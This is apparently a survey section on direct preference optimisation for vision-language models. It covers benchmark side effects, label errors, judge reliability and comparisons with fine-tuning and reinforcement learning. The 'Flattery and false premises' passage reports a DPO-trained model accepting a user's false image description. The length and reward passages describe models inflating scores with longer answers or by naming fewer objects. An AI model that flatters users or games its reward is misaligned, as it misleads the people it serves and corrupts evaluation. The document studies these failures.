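| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 180,000 | 59.6 → 55.0 | 75.8 → 73.7 | 80.0 → 72.9 |

Accuracy on GQA and SeedBench fell in every case, though usually by only 1 to 5 points. The judge still rated LLaVA-1.5's free-text answers higher, but the newer LLaVA-OneVision got worse on all three measures. These results are baselines in a paper that proposes a remedy for such losses, so they may understate how well ordinary DPO can perform. In Apple's comparison of datasets, GQA accuracy also fell after training on the full VLFeedback set, but hardly fell with 5,000 pairs.

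Nam and Jeong tested the better-known hallucination methods on questions that differ from the image descriptions most of them train on:

- HallusionBench has yes/no questions about charts, tables, maps and optical illusions.
- MMStar has 1,500 questions on perception, reasoning, science and mathematics, which its makers chose because they require the image.
- MMVP uses pairs of images that look different to people but similar to CLIP, and a model has to answer correctly for both.
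- CV-Bench tests counting, position, depth and distance.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. SENTINEL is a method that compares single sentences instead of whole descriptions.

| Training | HallusionBench | MMStar | MMVP | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 33.4 | 23.3 | 61.9 |
| HA-DPO | 48.1 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 61.4 |
| POVID | 46.5 | 33.6 | 25.3 | 62.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 35.1 | 34.0 | 24.0 | 42.4 |
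| OPA-DPO | 47.9 | 32.8 | 28.0 | 59.5 |
| SENTINEL | 47.6 | 33.6 | 24.6 | 61.9 |
| Vision-driven synthesis | 48.1 | 35.4 | 30.6 | 64.4 |

Most methods left these scores nearly unchanged, so large reductions in hallucination don't have to make a model worse at other tasks, though they rarely make it better. RLAIF-V is the exception, losing 12 points on HallusionBench and almost 20 on CV-Bench. Random guessing would get about half of HallusionBench's yes/no questions right, so RLAIF-V's score of 35.1% suggests that the model stopped answering in the required form, not that it understood less.

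Nam and Jeong's own method, vision-driven synthesis, improved all four scores after training on only 7,000 pairs of image descriptions. It also trained the image encoder, which many other methods leave frozen. To test whether the encoder had improved, Nam and Jeong froze it after training and fitted a simple classifier to its output. With eight labelled examples per class, the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, rose from 59.3% to 60.0%. The gain was small, so most of the improvement in answers probably came from changes to other parts of the model.

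### Charts, documents and specialist knowledge

Results on charts and diagrams depended on how researchers chose the preference pairs. Yu and colleagues compared pairs chosen by final answer with pairs chosen by rubric, testing Qwen3-VL-30B on science diagrams (AI2D), charts (ChartQA) and multi-step reasoning problems (M3CoT).

| Training | AI2D | ChartQA | M3CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.0 |
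| DPO, pairs chosen by final answer | 78.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by rubric | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 |

DPO on pairs chosen by final answer lowered accuracy on all three test sets, most of all on charts, even though the training and test questions were of the same kind. With rubrics, DPO raised accuracy slightly, but by only 0.7 points on charts.

For questions that require reading text in a photograph, *P²-DPO* measured the ratio of the model's attention on the area containing the answer to its attention on the rest of the image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO on human corrections raised this ratio from 14.7 to 15.6. But accuracy on TextVQA questions where the model's attention was already well focused fell slightly, from 66.3% to 65.7%, so more attention to the right area didn't lead to better reading. The paper's own method raised the ratio to 18.7 and accuracy to 70.1%.

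Longer document-style tasks can suffer more, as Zou and colleagues found when they tested ordinary DPO on KIE-HVQA.

Feng and colleagues ran one test of specialist knowledge, MMMU, which consists of university-level questions in fields such as medicine, engineering and art. PEA-DPO slightly lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on MMMU's main test set, from 35.3% to 33.4%. Most of the questions are multiple choice, often with four options, so the model started only about 10 points above guessing and had little specialist knowledge to lose.

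Feng and colleagues give no separate score for the medical questions, so the overall drop of 2 points on MMMU doesn't show how preference training affects the reading of X-rays or pathology slides. A medical description that leaves out a doubtful finding could also score well on hallucination while missing a disease, so medical benchmarks need to count omissions as well as false statements.

### Newer base models

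Nam and Jeong applied vision-driven synthesis to four newer open models from 2024 and 2025, with new preference pairs for each. The table compares them with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two columns show hallucination rates, and the last two show accuracies.

| Base model | Object HalBench, response-level (%) | AMBER Hal (%) | MMStar (%) | CV-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.3 → 4.0 | 36.8 → 9.6 | 33.4 → 35.4 | 61.9 → 64.4 |
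| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 11.6 → 9.6 | 8.3 → 7.8 | 48.3 → 48.2 | 55.0 → 56.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.6 → 5.0 | 38.8 → 29.4 | 49.5 → 52.2 | 75.8 → 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.0 → 7.6 | 26.4 → 23.3 | 59.8 → 61.7 | 78.3 → 78.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.3 → 7.3 | 24.6 → 17.3 | 66.3 → 67.9 | 81.6 → 81.4 |

The gains are much smaller for the newer models. On Object HalBench, these models started with much lower hallucination rates, and training reduced the number of descriptions containing hallucinations by only two to six out of 300. Low starting rates can't explain all the AMBER results, however. Kimi-VL started with a higher rate than LLaVA-1.5, but training cut its rate by only about a quarter, compared with three quarters for LLaVA-1.5. Nam and Jeong don't report coverage, so some of these gains could also come from the models naming fewer objects.

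The gains may be smaller because developers now often include preference training before they release a model. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, had already gone through DPO. Another possible reason is that researchers developed most of these methods and settings on LLaVA-1.5, and those settings may suit other models less well.

Results with ordinary DPO on newer models conflict. *P²-DPO* reports that training on RLHF-V's corrections hardly changed the AMBER hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL-3B (39.1% before, 39.5% after) or of the 7B version. *UE-DPO* reports that ordinary DPO on pairs from the same source roughly halved the 3B model's rate. Both teams used the same starting model and the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from how they trained or tested it. Neither result alone is a reliable guide to what DPO does for this model.

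LLaVA-OneVision-7B also showed smaller gains and did worse on other measures. In *DA-DPO*'s tests, ordinary DPO lowered the model's AMBER hallucination rate from 70.4% to 59.0%, but it also lowered coverage from 74.8% to 66.5% and the average MMHal-Bench rating from 2.76 to 2.61.

Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-30B on a broad private benchmark after three rounds of DPO, which used rubric-scored pairs and encouraged concise answers. The average score rose from 59.5 to 61.0. Most of the gain was in perception, which rose from 56.3 to 62.8, while reasoning stayed at about 51.6 and knowledge fell slightly, from 71.9 to 71.3. Instructing the original model to be concise lowered its average to 52.4, so DPO was much better at shortening answers without losing accuracy. The gain depended on the rule that a preferred answer must meet the essential criteria. Without that rule, the average after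 training was 58.4, lower than the original model's.

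## Whether people prefer the trained model's answers

DPO learns from preferences, but a rise in benchmark scores doesn't prove that people like the trained model's answers better. Agreement with human judgement can mean three different things:

- The implicit reward ranks new pairs of answers as people do.
- People choose the trained model's answers when they don't know which model wrote them.
- The model scores higher on benchmarks that stand in for people's judgement.

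A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the bus example, the reward margin can favour "red", the answer people prefer, while the model still answers "blue" more often. Most published evidence comes from the third kind of test.

### Comparisons by people

Wang and colleagues asked domain experts to compare answers on MMHal-Bench from two versions of the 3-billion-parameter Bunny, one trained with plain DPO and the other with mDPO. The experts judged the mDPO version's answer better or equally good on 89% of the questions.

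The 89% counts ties as well as wins for mDPO, so it overstates how clearly mDPO won. Plain DPO won about 11 of the 96 questions, and if 74 of the other 85 were ties, mDPO would also have won 11. The judge model rated mDPO 2.96 and DPO 2.28, which suggests a real advantage for mDPO. But both versions had gone through preference training, so comparing them doesn't show whether people prefer either one to the original Bunny.

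Yu and colleagues' evaluation of RLHF-V included a model that had not yet had preference training. Human evaluators found hallucinations in 65.1% of that model's answers and in 57.5% after ordinary DPO. The difference is 11 answers out of 146 and could be due to chance. The evaluators were also counting errors rather than choosing the answer they preferred.

Public voting sites, such as WildVision's, could supply many more human judgements. A visitor asks about an image, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. However, the models usually differ in size, training data and much else, so the votes measure the effect of DPO only if a developer enters the same model with and without it.

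### Human labels for 120,000 pairs

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 120,000 preference pairs from people, about 20 times as many as RLHF-V's later release. They started with 10 million questions, grouped the images by similarity and sampled from every group, which left about 30,000. Of these, 4,235 are about videos and 1,999 test safety. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open 72-billion-parameter models wrote the answers to the image questions.

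Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored answers for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, wrote down their reasons, and then ranked all the answers to each question. Questions with long answers took more than eight minutes each on average. If all the answers were equally poor, the annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they added errors to make a dispreferred one.

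Eight experts checked the labels and sent back poor ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often two annotators agreed, so it is unclear how many rankings a second group would reproduce.

They trained three models on the data with a variant of DPO. The largest, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, gave these results:

| Measure | Scored by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench, In-the-Wild | GPT-4o | 90.7 | 97.9 |
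| WildVision-Bench, win rate (%) | GPT-4o | 15.2 | 37.2 |
| MMHal-Bench, rating | GPT-4o | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%) | GPT-4o | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| POPE, hardest part (%) | stored answers | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| OCRBench, reading text (%) | stored answers | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| MME-RealWorld, high-resolution images, English (%) | stored answers | 48.4 | 47.0 |

These results compare a model before and after preference training, which the experts' comparison in the mDPO study did not do. The conversation scores rose clearly, but GPT-4o graded the conversations, and people only labelled the training data. Outside the safety tests, no accuracy score except OCRBench changed by more than 2.5 points.

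The MMHal-Bench rating rose by 0.86 after training, but the number of answers containing a hallucination stayed at 37 out of 96. The rating also rewards informative answers, so GPT-4o evidently rated the new answers higher because they were more informative.

The WildVision win rate more than doubled, but it is hard to interpret because WildVision and LLaVA-Bench ranked two of the models in opposite order before training. The 1-billion-parameter InternVL2 won 41.8% of its WildVision comparisons, far more than LLaVA-OneVision-7B, but scored 17 points lower on LLaVA-Bench.

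On the paper's safety tests, the average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%, but the model's accuracy at identifying dangerous items in images also fell, from 82% to 76%.

Zhang and colleagues also had LLaVA-OneVision-7B generate eight answers to each question and used reward models to choose the pairs. The resulting models did much worse than the one trained on the human-labelled pairs. But the human-labelled answers came from much stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of human judgement.

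### Does the implicit reward agree with people?

The MM-RLHF experiments indirectly tested the implicit reward. Zhang and colleagues wanted clear preferences to influence training more than doubtful ones. They first tried the approach of *β-DPO*, which uses the policy's own implicit rewards to judge how clear a preference is, but it didn't help.

They suggest that the human rankings may contain too little noise for the method to filter out, or that the implicit reward may be unreliable when the questions involve images. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measured benchmark scores and not how often the implicit reward agreed with the annotators.

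Their solution was a separate reward model, which writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. With $\delta$ for the difference between the scores of the two answers, they set

$$\beta(\delta) = 0.1\,\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big), \qquad w = k = 0.5.$$

A pair with $\delta = 2$ gets a $\beta$ of about 0.13, and no pair gets more than 0.15.

Zhang and colleagues set aside 170 pairs from their dataset to test how well reward models agree with people. The table shows the share of pairs that each model ranked as the annotators did, and the share of questions for which it ranked every pair as they did.

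| Model | Pairs (%) | Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic, comparing the two answers | 35 | 15 |
| LLaVA-Critic, scoring each answer alone | 45 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 50 |
| MM-RLHF's reward model | 85 | 67 |
| The same, given the annotators' reasons | 93 | 87 |

The last row suggests that the reward model's main difficulty is finding errors, since it scores answers accurately once someone has pointed out their errors. GPT-4o's agreement with people ranged from 95% of pairs for questions with long answers to 56% for those with short ones. These figures are rough because each kind of question had only ten examples.

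MM-RLHF's reward model had the advantage of learning from the same annotators. It did much worse on VL-RewardBench, which also consists of pairs with a known preference. The percentages below come from Zhang and colleagues for GPT-4o and from *Learning What Matters* (2026) for the rest.

| Model | General questions | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 |
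| MM-RLHF's reward model | 45.0 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 51.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 80.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 65.8 | 79.8 | 60.9 | 68.8 |

A reward model that agreed with its own annotators on 85% of pairs did hardly better on this test than guessing, which would score about 50%. Newer reward models do better with few parameters. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model that leads on six tests of this kind, four of which include images.

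A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a useful reward model. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that reward models' benchmark rankings did not predict how well they picked the best of several answers. Choosing between two answers may be easy when one is plainly wrong, but picking the best of many requires finer distinctions.

### Wrong answers in POPE's key

Benchmarks used in place of human judges have their own errors. Amirloo and colleagues reviewed 100 POPE errors and disputed up to 20 of them. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) later relabelled all 500 POPE images in *RePOPE*, requiring two people to agree on every label.

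| POPE's answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Many of the wrong "yes" labels came from similar objects, such as a scooter that the original annotators had called a motorcycle. The wrong "no" labels were mostly for objects that are hard to spot, such as people in the background. A teddy bear counted as ambiguous because the original annotators sometimes labeled one as a bear.

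Most of the errors are in the "yes" labels, so POPE gives too low a score to models that are cautious about answering "yes". PaliGemma2-3B, which answered "yes" to only 41% of the questions, rose from 14th to 4th of 17 models in F1 after the corrections. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth.

After preference training with OPA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5 answered "no" for 169 more of the objects that POPE lists as present. About 140 of the 1,500 "yes" labels are wrong and another 207 are ambiguous, so some of those extra "no" answers were probably right.

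Correcting the labels doesn't always make preference training look better. Neuhaus and Hein also tested InternVL2.5-26B with and without mixed preference optimisation, which combines DPO with other losses. On the original labels, the trained version's F1 was 1.3 points lower (88.8 against 90.1). On the corrected labels, it was 3.1 points lower (88.2 against 91.3). The trained version had become less cautious, and its false "yes" answers rose from about 215 to 319.

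Label errors matter most for strong models because they make few real mistakes. *SpecLook* (November 2026) tested a method that lets a model answer after one look at the image if the answer seems reliable. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of these answers were wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of those were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were real errors.

The wording of the questions is another problem. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, rewrote POPE's questions in negative form, which reversed the correct answers. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 50%, and it answered "yes" to only 2% of the new questions. Across 20 versions of nine models, scores on the original and negative questions correlated at only 0.36. A POPE score therefore partly reflects a model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no", which preference training can change without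 improving the model's vision.

### Should the judge see the image?

MMHal-Bench avoids yes/no questions but depends on a judge model, which in the original version isn't given the image. Amirloo and colleagues compared two models' results on the 96 questions and disagreed with the judge on 21 of them. For example, one model correctly answered that there were four people in a photograph, "a man, a woman, and two children". The judge gave it 1 out of 6 for hallucination, apparently because the reference answer gave only the number of people. In other cases the judge missed hallucinations.

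Their replacement judge, GPT-4o, gets the image as well as the same text and instructions. The table compares the two judges' ratings of LLaVA-1.6-7B.

| Training | Text-only judge | Judge with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| DPO on POVID | 3.16 | 3.07 |
| Online DPO | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Mixed DPO | 2.83 | 3.10 |
| DPO with image tokens hidden to make dispreferred answers | 2.61 | 2.71 |

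The text-only judge found that three of the four methods made the model worse, while the newer judge, which also sees the image, found that three made it better. The two judges are different versions of GPT-4, so access to the image may not explain the whole difference. Amirloo and colleagues checked the newer judge's verdicts by hand and found that they reflected real hallucinations better than the text-only judge's, but did not report how often the newer judge agreed with people.

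Yan and colleagues, by contrast, prefer a text-only judge, citing earlier work in which language models given detailed image descriptions judged better than models that saw the image. A judge that sees the image can also hallucinate, so *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) had annotators check the judges' explanations for hallucinations. The text-only approach works only if the description covers everything an answer might mention, and MMHal-Bench's short lists often don't. The original design is still in use, for example in *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (August 2026).

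### What judge models do well

Judges agree with people more often when the question is narrow and factual. In Sun and colleagues' original check of MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 and people agreed in 94% of cases on whether an answer contained a hallucination. *HALP* (2026) compared GPT-4 with the consensus of three experts on 200 examples and found 97% agreement.

Grading an answer on a scale is harder. Yan and colleagues had people check models' answers and measured how closely each benchmark's scores followed the human results. The correlation was 0.75 for MMHal-Bench's ratings and 0.96 for their own benchmark, where the judge decides whether the main answer matches a reference and then counts any other false statements.

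These correlations come from comparing models of very different quality. A judge can rank the best of 20 models above the worst and still fail to detect a small change in one model after DPO.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports that on Multimodal RewardBench, another test with human labels, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision chose the right answer for 77% of visual questions but only 56% of mathematics questions and 53% of coding questions. A judge that works well for photographs may therefore label pairs about charts or geometry poorly.

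Using several models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) had three models check answers about satellite and aerial images. One of them, GPT-5.2, agreed with the majority in 95% of cases, but its own vote counted towards that majority. The judges generally agreed less with people than with the majority, especially where the evidence in the image was weak.

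### Length and style

A long answer can seem more helpful even if it contains more errors. Sun and colleagues saw this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with ordinary RLHF and a larger reward model. Its LLaVA-Bench score rose from 86.3 to 93.4, while its MMHal-Bench rating stayed at 1.8. They attribute this to LLaVA learning to write longer answers. After they gave the reward model facts about the image and added penalties for length and wrong answers, the MMHal-Bench rating rose to 2.1 and the LLaVA-Bench score to 94.1.

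Sun and colleagues warn that brief or evasive answers can get high ratings on MMHal-Bench, and recommend using it together with LLaVA-Bench. Their own trained model gave an evasive answer about the motorcycle with no rider. It said that the image did not provide enough information to determine the rider's gender and that the rider might be a man, a woman or non-binary, but it did not say that nobody was riding.

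Small changes in the wording of a request can also affect answer length. Yan and colleagues compared "Describe the image." with "Provide a description of the image." One version of InstructBLIP wrote 105 words on average for the first request and 10 for the second. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell from 15.1% to 3.7%. A fair comparison of models before and after DPO should therefore use several wordings and report both answer length and the share of the image's objects that the answers mention.

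People may prefer a longer answer because it tells them more, so controlling for length by making the answers equally long would remove a real advantage along with the bias toward longer answers.

### Similar judges in training and testing

When models from the same family label the training pairs and score the results, the trained model may learn to produce the kind of answers that family rates highly. People ranked the answers in MM-RLHF, which reduces this risk. But GPT-4o wrote some of the answers, expanded the annotators' reasons into the critiques used to train the reward model, and graded the conversation benchmarks.

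OCRBench checks answers against stored ones, so a judge's bias can't explain the gain there, but it could explain the larger gains in conversation. A judge model from another company would help, though it may also favor long or confident answers, as GPT-4o does. A sample of human comparisons would be more convincing.

### Flattery and false premises

People often like to hear that they are right, so preference labels can reward a model for agreeing with the user, even when the question contains a false statement. Wang and colleagues show examples in which Bunny, after plain DPO, accepts a user's false description of an image and answers accordingly, while the mDPO version points out the mistake.

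Preference labels from judge models can train a model to answer questions that have no solution. Zhang and colleagues describe a geometry question that gave too little information to find the length of a side. GPT-4o ranked a wrong answer first, whereas the annotators recognised that the question couldn't be solved. DPO on GPT-4o's ranking would have taught the model to answer anyway. Annotators can prevent this if they are allowed to reject every answer and write a better one, as in MM-RLHF.

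The model answers each question in MMHal-Bench, POPE and AMBER only once, so these benchmarks don't measure whether it gives up a correct answer when the user objects.

### When people disagree

For VLFeedback, GPT-4V agreed with people on 76% of comparisons, as often as people agreed with each other. This is sometimes taken as the best a judge can do, but a better judge could exceed it. Suppose that on every pair each person independently picks the more popular answer with probability $p$. Two people then agree with probability

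$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which equals 0.76 when $p$ is about 0.86. A judge that always picked the more popular answer would agree with a single person 86% of the time.

Some disagreement reflects taste rather than noise, since some people want a full description and others a short one. *Diverging Preferences* (2025), which studied text-only models, found that style is a major source of these differences and that Bradley-Terry reward models and judge models both fail to account for them. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so a single label per pair can train a model towards one group's taste as if everyone shared it.

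Developers can collect several votes on each pair of answers and give less weight to pairs people disagree on. They can also ask about accuracy and helpfulness separately, because people who disagree about the right length may still agree on the color of a bus in the image. MM-RLHF includes separate scores for these, but Zhang and colleagues note that current training methods make little use of them.

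## Comparison with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains only on good answers, while DPO also needs a worse answer to compare with each one. Unlike most reinforcement learning, DPO does not require generating and scoring new answers throughout training. The table compares the usual versions of each method.

| Method | What the developer supplies | Extra models during training | New answers during training |
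|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | a good answer to each question | none | none |
| DPO, IPO, SLiC | preference pairs | reference model | none |
| PPO | preference pairs to train a reward model | reference, reward and value models | one or more per question |
| RLOO | preference pairs to train a reward model | reference and reward models | several per question |
| GRPO with checkable answers | a stored answer to each question | reference model | several per question |

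Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating new answers. A model can compute the probability of a stored 100-token answer in one pass, but it needs 100 steps, one after another, to generate a new one. DPO avoids those steps by training on stored answers. However, it processes two answers per example, while supervised fine-tuning processes one, and it also needs their probabilities under the reference model.

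### The same pairs without the dispreferred answers

To compare DPO with supervised fine-tuning on equal terms, researchers can train one model on preference pairs and another on only the preferred answers from those pairs. Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) did this in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, using models that combine a Qwen2.5 language model and a SigLIP2 image encoder. They gave all the models the same initial training on about 3 million examples, then applied either supervised fine-tuning or DPO to each using 20,000 examples, and tested them on 16 benchmarks.

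DPO did better, mostly on questions that depend on details in the image. With one of the encoders, it led by 4.2 points on questions about charts and text in images and by 2.4 points on tests of visual perception. On science and mathematics questions, the lead was as small as 0.3 points.

DPO also needed less data. A model trained with DPO on 3,000 examples averaged 60.4, compared with 59.5 for supervised fine-tuning on 40,000. Each DPO example contains two answers, but that is still only 6,000 answers, compared with 40,000.

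In one training pair, the question is whether there are curtains on the window, and both answers say there are. The preferred answer adds that they have a floral pattern, while the other calls them white. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the preferred answer, including the parts the model already gets right. In DPO, the shared opening cancels out, so the update depends on the description of the curtains.

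DPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning varied with the kind of answers in the data. With a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the lead was 1.9 points on the original data, 1.2 points on data without marked-up reasoning, and 0.8 points on data with only short answers. DPO's score fell from 61.0 on the original data to 60.1 on short answers, while supervised fine-tuning's score stayed about the same, at 59.3. DPO therefore seems to benefit from something in long answers that supervised fine-tuning can't use.

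Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026), in *S2H-DPO*, ran the same kind of comparison on questions about several images at once. In one type of pair, the model has to find and describe the image with a peacock. The preferred answer describes that image, and the dispreferred one describes the whole set. These are the accuracies of LLaVA-1.5-7B on three multi-image benchmarks, in per cent:

| Training | BLINK | MANTIS | NLVR2 | Average |
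|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 41.9 | 52.1 | 43.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.5 | 45.2 | 55.1 | 46.9 |
| DPO | 43.4 | 47.9 | 55.6 | 49.0 |

DPO again outperformed supervised fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced 3.2 of the 5.3 points gained. If DPO were compared only with the original model, all 5.3 points would appear to come from preference training.

The choice of learning rate can distort comparisons between DPO and supervised fine-tuning. Song and colleagues found that DPO works best at much lower rates, so using the same rate for both would put one at a disadvantage.

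### Changes to the image encoder

Most of the DPO runs described so far trained only the language model. Song and colleagues trained all the parameters, so they could examine how each method changed the encoder. They removed the encoder from the trained model, froze it and fitted simple classifiers to its output.

| Training of the full model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
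| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.5 | 30.2 |
| DPO | 50.5 | 30.9 |

ImageNet tests whether the encoder's output identifies the main object in a photograph. The segmentation test checks whether the output identifies the kind of object in each small square of the image, so it measures whether the encoder preserves the locations of objects. DPO did better on both tests, though only slightly on segmentation. More training data improved the ImageNet result for DPO but not for supervised fine-tuning.

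The researchers also mapped which parts of an image produced the largest gradients in the encoder. In their examples, DPO's gradients were concentrated on the areas relevant to the question, while those from supervised fine-tuning were more scattered. This fits the explanation that DPO trains on the difference between two answers, but a few example images are weak evidence.

To test whether the better encoders also help a different language model, Song and colleagues put them, still frozen, into new vision-language models. With the 400-million-parameter SigLIP2, the average benchmark score was 52.4 for the original encoder, 54.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 55.6 after DPO. Both trained encoders had gone through the first stage with 3 million examples, so using DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning in the second stage accounts for only 1.0 of the 3.2 points gained over the original encoder.

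These results qualify the earlier point that preference training can't recover details the encoder misses. That limit applies when the encoder stays frozen.

### PPO and RLOO on LLaVA 1.6

In their study at Apple, Amirloo and colleagues compared DPO with two reinforcement learning algorithms that use a reward model. PPO estimates with a value model how much reward to expect, and reinforces answers that do better than expected. RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, replaces the value model with a comparison among $k$ answers to the same question. The advantage of answer $i$, which sets how strongly training reinforces it, is

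$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

Amirloo and colleagues used $k = 4$. If the four rewards are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first answer has an advantage of 2 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.67.

The researchers first trained a reward model on POVID, a dataset in which GPT-4V adds errors to good answers. Reinforcement learning with this reward model failed because the policy's answers collapsed during training. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to recognise edited text instead of hallucination, which would have made it little use for scoring the policy's own answers, since they contain no such edits.

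Training was stable with a reward model built from VLFeedback, the much larger dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4V. The table shows these results and those of two alternatives to DPO that also learn from stored pairs.

| Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench (with image) | LLaVA-Bench | TextVQA | Object coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 64.85 | 68.13 |
| DPO | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 64.56 | 73.48 |
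| PPO | 87.54 | 3.09 | 80.17 | 63.90 | 67.19 |
| RLOO | 87.17 | 2.72 | 78.72 | 63.59 | 64.57 |
| IPO | 87.62 | 3.11 | 82.34 | 65.09 | 69.81 |
| SLiC | 88.28 | 3.15 | 81.99 | 64.59 | 74.32 |

PPO matched DPO on MMHal-Bench, but the model trained with PPO named fewer of the objects in the image. RLOO did worse than DPO on nearly everything. Neither method did well enough to justify the extra work of training a reward model and generating answers.

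The comparison isn't fully matched. All the methods used POVID's images and questions, but DPO learned from POVID's preference pairs, while PPO and RLOO learned from a reward model trained on other preferences. A better reward model might have changed the result. With the existing one, runs that reached higher rewards did no better on the benchmarks than runs that stayed closer to the reference model.

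IPO and SLiC differ from DPO only in the loss. IPO stops widening the margin once it reaches a finite target, and SLiC stops once the margin is large enough for its hinge loss to fall to zero.

IPO and SLiC both scored more than 3 points higher than DPO on LLaVA-Bench, and SLiC was at least as good as DPO on every measure in the table. Limiting the margin may have helped, although LLaVA-Bench scores are noisy. The researchers tuned all three methods and reported the best run of each, so the small differences in the other columns don't show which method is better.

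### Rewards that a program can check

Newer work on reinforcement learning often replaces the reward model with a program that compares the model's answer with a stored one. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) describes as a simpler form of PPO without the value model. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, and each gets an advantage relative to the group:

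$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the question is how many people are waiting for the bus, and the correct answer is two. If the policy answers "two", "three", "two" and "four", the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all four answers were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. With DPO, the model could still learn from a stored pair that includes the right answer.

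The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right].$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that generated the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio more than $\epsilon$ away from 1 before the policy generates new answers. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so, as in DPO, a single label applies to the whole answer.

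*SFT or RL?* (2025) uses four rules to check answers about images:

- For counting questions, the number must match.
- For multiple-choice questions, the letter must match.
- For mathematics, a program checks whether two expressions are equivalent.
- For locating an object, the reward is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover.

The last rule gives partial credit, so two boxes of equal size that overlap by half earn a reward of one third. *Learning Deliberately, Acting Intuitively* (2025) adds a reward for putting the reasoning and the final answer in separate marked sections, which makes the answer easy to extract.

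Open-ended descriptions don't have a single right answer. Suppose the stored description is "A red bus is at the kerb and two people are waiting." A model that writes "Two passengers stand beside a red bus" is also right, but its description shares few words with the stored one. A description that changes only "red" to "blue" shares 11 of the 12 words and is wrong. A program could instead count the mentioned objects that aren't in the image, as CHAIR does, but the policy could then raise its reward by naming fewer objects. Open-ended descriptions therefore usually need a person or a judge model to assess them. DPO suits this task better than a rule-based reward because it only requires them to decide which of two descriptions is better.

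Even short answers can be hard to check. In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did not use stored answers to select preference pairs for general image questions. A stored answer may be a single word, and a program can mark a correct synonym or full sentence as wrong.

Shukla and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. GRPO rewarded the model for keeping answers close to 20 tokens long, following the required format and producing answers similar to a stored one.

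| Training | BLINK | MANTIS | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 79.6 | 49.7 |
| DPO | 53.9 | 81.7 | 50.6 |
| GRPO | 61.3 | 70.6 | 61.7 |

The paper's GRPO comparison appears to swap the BLINK and MANTIS headings, so this table uses the labels from the paper's main results. The untrained model's BLINK score also comes from the main results, because the GRPO comparison gives a different figure, 47.0.

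GRPO gained far more than DPO on two benchmarks but lost 9 points on MANTIS, while DPO made small gains on all three. Shukla and colleagues attribute the loss to GRPO's sensitivity to its rewards and settings. On NLVR2, where the task is to judge whether a statement about two photographs is true, the untrained model did no better than guessing. Some of GRPO's gain there could come from learning to answer in the expected format, which two of its three rewards encouraged.

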